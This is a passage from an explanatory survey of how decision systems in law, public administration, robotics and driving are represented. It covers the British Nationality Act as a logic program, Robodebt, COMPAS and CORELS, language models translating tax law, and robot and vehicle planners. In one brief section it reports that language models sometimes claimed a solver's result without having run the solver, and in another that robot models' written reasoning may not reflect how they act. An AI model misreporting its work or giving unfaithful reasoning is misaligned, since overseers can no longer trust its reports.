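For long treatment plans, a planning model has the advantage that its reward can include a patient's preferences. If the model has a separate reward for time at home, the doctor can change its weight in front of the patient and see whether the recommended treatment changes. The AI Clinician did not use this advantage, as its reward counted only survival at 90 days. It would have recommended the same treatment for a patient who dreaded months on a ventilator as for one who wanted every chance of survival.

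## Choosing a representation in law and public administration

A doctor can change a treatment plan to suit the patient. An official deciding on a benefit, a tax bill or a visa has less freedom, because the decision has to follow from the law. Software that makes or prepares such decisions therefore has to work within four constraints:

- The decision needs a legal ground. The official must be able to name the provision that allows it, and an accurate prediction is not a provision.
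- The person affected can contest the decision, so they need to know which facts and which rule to dispute.
- Like cases must be treated alike. A stochastic policy, which might refuse one applicant and accept an identical one, would be unacceptable.
- Many legal terms, such as "reasonable excuse", call for judgment.

Written rules can include references to their legal basis, give people something specific to dispute and produce the same result when the facts are the same. They are much less useful for terms that call for judgment.

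### A statute as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logical rules for the programming language Prolog, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The full translation had about 500 rules, of which about 150 ran on the small computers of the time.

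Section 1(1) covers people born in the UK after the Act took effect. In slightly simplified form, its rule is:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The person becomes a citizen under section 1(1) on their date of birth |
| Condition 1 | Their place of birth is the UK |
| Condition 2 | Their date of birth is 1 January 1983 or later |
| Condition 3 | On that date, their father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the UK |

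The program chained backward and answered WHY and HOW questions, as MYCIN did. When a user asked whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it prompted the user for Peter's date and place of birth and his father's details. It then answered yes, and printed the derivation when the user typed "how". Peter had become a citizen under section 1(1) on 3 May 1983, was still alive on 16 January 1984, and had not lost his citizenship in between. Anyone contesting the answer could see which fact or section to dispute.

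The rules were harder to write than to read. The first version of section 1(1) did not record when a person became a citizen or under which section, though later sections of the Act depend on both. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent" had to become "parent on a given date" throughout the program.

The provision on abandoned babies caused a worse problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Like many rule interpreters, Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knew who the parents were, a simple translation would therefore conclude that neither qualified and deny the baby the citizenship that the Act grants. Sergot and colleagues avoided the error by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only once both parents had been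 identified.

The program could not determine whether someone was "of good character", because the Act does not define the phrase. Sergot and colleagues suggest assuming that such a condition holds and including the assumption in the answer, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Similarly, where the Secretary of State has discretion to extend a time limit in special circumstances, they added a condition to the rule that the Secretary has decided to do so. The program can then record the decision, but a person still has to make it and give the reasons.

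### Arguing from earlier cases

Lawyers often argue about open terms by comparing the case with earlier ones. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that did this for trade secret disputes. It described each case by features that favour one side or the other, such as how many outsiders had seen the secret. It then produced a three-step argument: a precedent for one side, a response that pointed out differences or cited a precedent with the opposite result, and a rebuttal. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, also linked the features to broader legal issues, so it could generate arguments about whether a difference mattered.

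Suppose a company kept a secret recipe in a safe but showed it to a supplier during negotiations, and the supplier copied it. In an earlier case, a company that took similar precautions won, but its supplier had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company can argue from its precautions, and the supplier can respond that it signed no such agreement. The company can then reply that the supplier must have known from the precautions that the recipe was secret.

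This kind of explanation suits a term like "reasonable precautions" because it includes the case against the result, but the judge must still decide which argument is stronger. People also have to describe each case to the program, and whether a safe counts as a precaution may be what the parties dispute.

### Robodebt: readable and unlawful

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. According to Services Australia, the agency responsible for welfare payments, the scheme used averaged tax data to calculate debts when differences remained unexplained. Averaging spread a person's earnings evenly over the period, regardless of when they had earned the money.

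Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, has no income and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
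| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,850. Anyone with a calculator could follow the method, and a trace of it would be faithful. The method was unlawful because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot establish. A lawyer quoted in the Law Society Journal said the scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money.

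The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. After the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement. SBS reported that the royal commission into the scheme found it "neither fair nor legal". In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

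People had contested their debts successfully long before the court ruling. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. Someone who appealed could have a debt cancelled, while someone with the same facts who did not appeal kept paying. A right to contest individual decisions therefore doesn't ensure that anyone corrects the rule behind them.

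The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. The second recommendation addresses the fault more directly. If every rule in the scheme had needed a legal citation, as in the nationality program, the agency would have had to find a provision that allowed averaging.

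### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the formula secret. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his high COMPAS scores. He argued that the formula's secrecy violated his right to due process.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

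Checking the inputs is not enough if nobody can tell how much each one matters. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board denied him parole. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show what difference the mistake had made.

In 2017 Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. It minimises

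$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least one more case in every hundred. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
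2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS were each right about two-thirds of the time, which makes them a practical example of the Rashomon set. On this evidence, keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate. A defendant could check the list's result in a minute and show exactly how an error in their record had changed it.

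Equal accuracy doesn't make either method fair, because a third of the predictions are wrong and the errors can fall unevenly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published these figures for COMPAS in Broward County:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
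| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the first two rows. The tool's maker defended it with the third, which shows that a high rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two sides could not both be satisfied:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

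FPR, FNR and PPV are the rates in the first, second and third rows, and $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends. In these data $p$ was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If FNR and PPV had been the same for both groups, FPR would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The formula applies to every yes-or-no prediction, including the CORELS list, so somebody has to decide which kind of inequality is worse.

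The list makes other problems easy to see. It treats young men differently from young women. It also predicts arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood can make its residents look more dangerous. Most importantly for a court, the rules describe what happened to other people, so a defendant with four old convictions can check that rule 3 applies but can't use the list to argue that he has changed.

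### Language models that write the rules

Translating statutes into code by hand is slow, and people describe their circumstances in ordinary language, so researchers use language models to turn the facts, and sometimes the statute, into code. A solver, which is a program that applies logical rules exactly, then computes the answer.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 100 invented tax cases under nine edited sections of US tax law. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax owed, to the nearest dollar. The system gave no answer if the code failed to run or took more than ten seconds.

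| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Expected cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 translates statute and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 translates facts, with a hand-coded statute | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3 answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 translates statute and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 translates facts, with a hand-coded statute | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |

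With the hand-coded statute, the model's input also included five similar cases that people had already translated. The cost includes mistakes and refusals but not the work of coding the statute. A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes. Overpaid tax counts in full. Underpaid tax incurs a 20% penalty, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due.

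The $16 figure makes the best system look safer than it is. Five refusals account for $13.50 of it, so the nine wrong answers add only $2.28 per return on average. When Jurayj and colleagues required two runs of the same system to agree, wrong answers fell to six and refusals rose to ten. The cost rose to $29 because the three wrong answers removed had cost nothing under this formula. A tax authority should still prefer the double check, since it has to apply the law correctly even when a wrong answer costs little.

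The double check also shows that the translations were unstable. When GPT-5 had to translate both the statute and the facts, the two runs failed to produce a matching answer in 64 of the 100 cases. If an agency let a model translate the statute anew for every applicant, it could easily treat identical applicants differently. It should instead use one approved translation for everyone.

A fixed translation also stays more accurate when the law changes. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers in the same tax rules and cases. On yes-or-no questions that involved calculation, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% correct to 73%. With hand-coded rules and a solver, it stayed at 95%. The original test was probably in the models' training data, but the altered questions may also have been harder, because their false amounts differed from the true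 ones by only 1–5%. On questions without calculation, such as whether someone is a dependant, GPT-5 did better answering directly (90% against 81%).

### Can a model translate the statute too?

The models of early 2026 often failed on difficult legal cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hard problems selected from tax, housing and immigration law, and the best score on the tax calculations was 44.4%. In housing law, more than 93% of the persistent errors analysed came from applying the wrong rule. A solver can't detect this mistake because it correctly executes whatever rule it is given. Letting models look up provisions as they work helps stronger ones, but *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) found that it often made weaker ones worse at numerical tasks.

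Newer models do far better on tax forms, which leave less to interpret than statutes do. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026) had models translate US tax forms into code, test it on sample returns and repair the parts that gave wrong values. GPT-6 calculated 66% of returns correctly with web search but no code. The code it wrote calculated 95% correctly at the first attempt and 100% after repair.

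Code can pass every test return and still contain errors. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the code's branches, the alternative paths it follows in different circumstances. Han and colleagues also compared 50 randomly chosen calculations written by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a human-written reference. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. The model was wrong in six of these, and the reference was wrong in the seventh because it used a $400,000 amount for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

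These mistakes are dangerous because the code still runs normally. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a model from January 2024 left out time unless someone explicitly asked for it, much as the first version of the nationality program did. The paper recommends checking every translation against test cases with known answers.

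Models also fill gaps in a text with assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 400 conclusions about confidentiality agreements. Of these, 89 had originally been labelled as supported or contradicted by the contract, but under strict logic the contract neither proved nor disproved them. For example, a clause may cover information disclosed in any form without mentioning speech. A lawyer would probably include speech, but a solver can do so only if someone states that assumption, which the other side in a dispute can then challenge.

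Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes reported a solver's result without having run the solver. An agency should therefore take the result and the derivation directly from the solver's log, never from the model's output.

### Dividing up the decision

Few legal decisions suit a single representation, so an agency should choose one for each part:

| Part of the decision | Reasonable choice | What it needs |
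|---|---|---|
| Dates, thresholds and arithmetic | Written rules | A provision cited for every rule, and a lawyer who approves the translation |
| Turning letters and forms into facts | A learned model | A chance for the person to correct the facts before the decision |
| Choosing which files to inspect first | A short rule list, or a learned model if it is clearly more accurate | Error rates for each group, and no effect on the outcome itself |
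| Open terms such as "good character" | An official, with similar precedents to compare | Written reasons that address the opposing argument |
| Discretion and punishment | Neither rules nor a learned model | A person with the authority to decide and the time to do so |

The lawyer who approves a translation should test cases just above and below every threshold, cases with missing facts, and every exception. Cases the software refuses to decide should go to an official who has time for them. If GPT-5's 5% refusal rate held for a million tax returns, officials would have to handle 50,000 of them, and an agency that hadn't planned for this would be tempted to let the software guess.

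Written rules also make it easier to correct other cases when a tribunal finds a decision unlawful because of a faulty rule. If the log records which rules each decision used, the agency can list everyone the rule affected and recalculate their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

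## Choosing a representation in robotics

An agency can recalculate a benefit after it finds a faulty rule, but no correction undoes the harm when a robot knocks someone over. Robots also rely on noisy sensors, which may miss a glass door altogether, and they work around visitors and cleaners who have never read a manual. And they have to decide at several speeds at once, so engineers usually divide the software into layers:

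| Layer | How often it typically decides | Example for an inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task choice | Every few seconds or minutes | Charge the battery before visiting the pump room |
| Motion planning | Several times a second | Go round a pallet on the left |
| Joint control | Hundreds of times a second | Turn the left wheel slightly faster |

A joint controller that makes 500 decisions a second makes 300,000 in a ten-minute trip, and hardly anyone will ask about them. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), 100 people watched or read about household robots and wrote down the questions they would ask the robots. Of the 1,893 questions, 21.4% were about details of the task, such as which ingredients went into a salad, and only 2.7% were about how the robot worked.

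Why-questions made up 9.8% of the questions, and participants rated them second-lowest in importance. Participants cared most about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure the job was done correctly. The videos were short and mostly showed robots succeeding, so the study may understate how much people want reasons after an accident. One participant asked why a robot had bumped into a bed, and the cause may lie in a lower layer, such as motion planning or a sensor. The lower layers therefore need a data recorder, but it is mainly the top layer that has to represent its decisions in a form people can question.

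### Three symbolic ways to choose a task

Suppose a robot has to photograph a pressure gauge in a pump room. It needs a 30% charge to set out and has 25%, so it goes to its charger, and a technician asks why. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The robot might use a behaviour tree, which Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe as a popular way to control robots. The software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the top of the tree. Each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds or is running. The inspection needs one sequence with three children:

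1. A fallback: check that the battery is at 30% or more, or else charge it.
2. Drive to the pump room.
3. Photograph the gauge.

At 25% the check fails, so the fallback starts charging. Charging returns "running", so the sequence does not advance. To answer the technician, Love and colleagues' software builds a causal model of the tree and searches it for changes that would have led to the other action. The answer is that the robot is charging because its battery is at 25%, and at 30% it would have driven to the pump room.

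They tested this on a simulated robot that runs memory exercises, using a tree with 33 nodes. They changed one thing about the simulated user, such as how frustrated the person was, and asked the software to explain the first difference in the robot's behaviour. In all 196 runs where the behaviour changed, the true cause was among the explanations. Two small language models given the same information found it in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. However, there was no user study, and the software returned nearly ten explanations on average and as many as 37, so a further step is needed to pick the useful one. The method also assumes that the same state always leads to the same result, which is doubtful when sensors are noisy and wheels slip.

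A correct explanation of one decision can hide a fault in the tree. Because every tick starts again from the top, this robot repeatedly leaves the charger at 30%, drops to 29% in the corridor and turns back. Whenever the technician asks why it turned back, the correct answer is low battery, but the engineer needs to see the pattern and add a lower battery limit for turning back.

A task planner works out the sequence of actions itself. Engineers describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can do it, and its effects. For example, driving to the pump room requires a 30% charge, which charging provides. The planner finds the plan "charge, drive, photograph", and the link between the effect of charging and the precondition for driving explains why the robot charges first.

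*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers "why not?" questions by turning each one into an extra constraint and planning again. If the technician asks why the robot didn't take the south corridor, the planner has to use that corridor and might find a plan that takes 14 minutes instead of 9. If the technician asks why the robot didn't visit the gauge before charging, no plan satisfies the constraint. The software then has to find the precondition that blocks it, because saying only that it's impossible wouldn't explain why.

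The third option is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored facts, its desires are goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes how people write a library of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition that must hold. Suppose a low battery triggers two plans, one to use the charger and one to ask a technician for a fresh battery. If the robot uses the charger, it can explain that it wants to inspect the gauge, believes the charger is free, and prefers charging to interrupting someone. That preference, which researchers call a valuing, has no obvious place in the behaviour tree.

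Explanations that list every goal, belief and preference soon become tedious. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* keeps only the factors that separate the chosen action from the alternative the user asked about. In an example about fetching coffee, this cuts six factors to two. In a study with 104 people, those who read the short explanations trusted the system more than those who read the full ones. But neither group trusted it significantly more than people who got no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios the full explanation made people less confident that the system had acted correctly. The systems described in the study were behaving properly, so the results don't show whether short explanations would help people notice a mistake.

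### Correcting the person's model

Often the technician needs only the one fact they have wrong, not the robot's whole reasoning. Sakai and Nagai imagine a robot that is sent for a cold drink and goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Its owner needs to hear that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give this a definition. Let $M^R$ be the robot's model of the task, $M^H$ the person's idea of that model, and $\pi^*$ the robot's plan. The plan has the lowest possible cost in $M^R$, but in $M^H$ something cheaper seems to be available. A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns $M^H$ into a new model $\hat{M}$ in which

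$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

where the left side is the cost of the robot's plan and the right side is the cost of the best plan. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, and the software searches for the smallest set that works.

In one example, a Fetch robot may topple over if it moves with its arm out, so it plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Someone who thinks the robot can move with its arm in any position will see tucking as a waste of time. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

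The person still doesn't know that the robot must also crouch before it moves, or that tucking the arm makes it crouch. If they later learn only that it must crouch, the plan will look wrong again, because it has no separate step for crouching. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can make the plan look wrong again, but monotonic explanations are longer.

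The method assumes that the robot knows what the person believes, though in practice it has to estimate this. It also assumes that the robot's own model is correct. If the technician expected the robot to take the south corridor because a colleague reopened it an hour ago, the robot's model needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the person may argue back, but their algorithms only change the person's model. A minimal explanation may also not be the best one, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value equally short corrections differently. Finally, a neural network has no list of preconditions to compare with the person's, and Baier and colleagues note that researchers have done very little to bring the method to reinforcement learning.

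### A design for hazardous sites

The 2022 design by Luckcuck and colleagues, for a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, divides the work most cautiously. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as where to go next, and machine learning is confined to narrow functions such as classifying camera images. All information goes through the central component described earlier, which contains the agent and an "Explainer", except that other parts may exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck if the central component receives the same data at the same time.

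They chose a BDI agent partly because engineers can verify its decisions. For agents written in the language GWENDOLEN, an existing tool checks the program exhaustively before the robot starts operating. For example, it could prove that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A proof that the rover avoids drums covers only the drums its image classifier detects, a limit it shares with the proof about the car's "lane clear" output.

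The checking tool exists, and other researchers had already generated explanations from BDI agents' logs. The combined design was only a proposal, so there is no evidence yet about how useful its explanations are to operators or how much the central routing slows the system.

### Controllers that learn to move

Learned controllers have improved quickly. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot actions directly.

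In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its most capable model of this kind, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Google's results. Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 5% to 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, and from 0% to 70% for untying a bow. In Mercedes factories in Germany and Hungary, humanoid robots using the model sort and place car parts with a 96% success rate. General-purpose models are catching up. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9% on 42 simulated tasks, better than most models built for robots.

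Nobody has written a behaviour tree that ties bows, so for skills like this there is little point in asking how much performance would be lost by using a readable controller. But a robot with a 96% success rate that does 500 tasks in a shift will fail about 20 times, and people will want those failures explained.

Some of these models write out their reasoning before they move. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. The researchers compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. Further training often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the path doesn't depend much on the text. An annotator judged the reasoning, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and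 path inconclusive.

They then trained a model to keep its reasoning consistent at every step, from scene description to final movement. This made the reasoning more consistent, but they point out that a model can write a consistent account and compute its action some other way. A stronger test is to overwrite the written reasoning. If an engineer changes "take the left bracket" to "take the right bracket" and the arm still goes left, the sentence wasn't controlling the arm.

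Even a robot's explanation that it did something because it was told to can be doubtful. *LangForce* (2026) trained a controller on tabletop tasks without showing it the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a controller that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training data that the task could usually be inferred from the image alone. High scores on such tasks therefore can't show that the second controller followed its instructions, though this result doesn't prove that it ignored them.

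### When a language model writes the plan

A common compromise is to have a language model propose the steps and symbolic software check them. In *SLoSa* (2026), the checker tests first whether every action's preconditions hold, then whether the plan breaks a safety constraint, and then whether it reaches the goal. The first failed check gives the reason for the refusal. If the model proposes driving to the pump room at 25% charge, the log records an unmet precondition but not whether the route was also unsafe, because the checker stops at the first failure.

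The language model can also write the planning model, which defines the actions with their preconditions and effects. This saves far more work but is riskier. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that such models can look plausible and still have the wrong meaning. For example, if the generated model omits the requirement that the light be on when the robot photographs the gauge, the planner finds a valid plan and every check passes, but the robot comes back with a black picture. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which generates planning models from a demonstration, adds a check that the resulting plan fits the intended task. It describes this check as a stand-in for formal verification, because it is hard to verify formally, without an expert, that the model and the demonstration describe the same task. Someone who knows the pump room should read the preconditions before the robot relies on them.

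### What moves the boundary

Symbolic plans make a robot's choice of tasks easier to certify. In a nuclear waste store, for example, a regulator can examine the plan library and a proof about it, and engineers can measure how often the image classifier misses a drum. A single network that both chooses tasks and recognises drums is much harder to certify. A waste store also changes slowly, so the plans stay useful for years, which justifies the effort of writing them.

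Changing tasks favor a learned model instead. A household robot may get a request that nobody foresaw, and engineers can't write a plan for every request. It makes sense to let a learned model propose the steps and to keep a short list of constraints that apply to every task, such as never carrying boiling water past a child. As with the car's shield, the log will make it easier to explain why the robot refused an action than why it took one.

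When robots work beside people, learned controllers cope better with clutter, but the robot must also be understandable to bystanders, who have no time to ask a question and may not know that it can answer. Some of the explanation therefore has to come from how the robot moves, and Baier and colleagues describe research on motion that makes a robot's intention obvious to anyone watching. A simple rule that stops the robot when a person comes too close should run below the network that moves the arm and have its own log entries.

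If people who work with the robot every day resemble the participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study, many of the questions they care about most will be "what if" questions. A behaviour tree or a planner can answer these by running the imagined case. Answering them with a learned controller requires a realistic simulation of that case, which a technician in the pump room is unlikely to have.

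## Choosing a representation in driving

Driving companies depend on realistic simulators because the most dangerous situations are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so its software has little time to choose an action. It also has to follow traffic laws that have exceptions. In Britain, for example, drivers must not cross a solid white line on their side of the road, but the Highway Code lets them cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Software that applies this exception has to distinguish a parked truck from one waiting in a queue. After a crash, investigators, insurers and courts will want the car's record.

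### Vehicle rules in December 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, monitor it in service, and equip it to store safety-relevant data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says an earlier draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and set no single pass mark. The rules leave the choice of representation open, and an expert quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) calls them technology-neutral.

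The rules have two legal forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the UK and EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which has no effect in the US until regulators there write it into national rules.

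The UK also has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It holds automated cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and makes a named company responsible for how each car drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves them before sale. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes. California law requires automated cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

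The UN recorder may cover less. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the car waited behind the truck for forty seconds, then pulled out and crashed, those images might show the pass but not what changed the car's decision.

### What "rule-based" means here

Driving researchers call a planner rule-based if people wrote it by hand. Most of these planners generate possible movements, score them and choose the best, so they are closer to planning with an explicit model than to a list of if-then rules like MYCIN's.

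The best-known example is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built on a formula from 2000 called the Intelligent Driver Model. The formula sets the car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the gap it should keep. Engineers choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. Behind the truck, $v$ is 0 and $s$ has shrunk to $s^*$, so the acceleration is $a - 0 - a = 0$ and the car remains stopped until the truck moves.

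PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds and three positions (the lane centre and one metre to either side), which gives 15 plans. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps the same speed and direction, and scores it for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. It carries out the best plan, or brakes hard if even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds.

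An engineer can log all 15 scores and see exactly why PDM-Closed chose one plan over the others. But PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so the faithful explanation for not passing the truck is that none of the 15 plans included passing.

### Hand-written and learned planners on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Planners receive a detailed map and the positions of other road users, so the test leaves out most perception errors. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

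In closed-loop tests, PDM-Closed scored 92 when other cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. Many learned planners train by predicting what a human driver did next, but this is a different skill from driving. PDM-Closed scored only 44 for prediction. One small network scored 86 for prediction but only about 50 when it drove, because its errors accumulated until it left the road.

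PDM-Closed scores its plans much as nuPlan scores the driving, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge. This probably inflates its lead, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the Intelligent Driver Model on its own has no such scoring and still beat the learned planners, with scores of 77 and 76.

Learned planners have since caught up. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner that already includes some hand-written selection. A shared checker rejects any plan that would cause a collision, and a scoring formula chooses among the rest.

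| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with hand-written selection | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Combination | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

In 1,118 scenes with reacting traffic, the original PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* planners each caused 25 collisions. Mosaic, which combines them and adds a new checker, caused 16. The improvement came from the checker, not the combination. With the same checker, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 collisions and FlowDrive\* alone caused 15, while the combination without any checker caused 40. The planners' own checks worked only below 18 km/h, whereas the new checker works at every speed and brakes about twice as hard.

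Combining the planners raised the driving score, most of all in the unusual scenes. There are only 80 of these, ten of each type, and even Mosaic scored just 27 in the ten that required overtaking a parked vehicle.

A hand-written planner can do much better on the unusual scenes if it has the right manoeuvres. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed so that it could change lanes and use the oncoming lane. The extended planner, RAD, scored 72 on this benchmark, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. When the road is blocked, RAD reduces its penalty for driving on the wrong side, much like the Highway Code's exception. An auditor can find this rule in the code and ask who approved it. However, some of RAD's candidate paths come from recorded human driving, so it isn't purely hand-written.

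### The same contest with imperfect perception

A real car has to plan with whatever its perception system reports. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested planners under this condition using UniAD, a neural network that detects vehicles in camera images, predicts their movements and then plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images.

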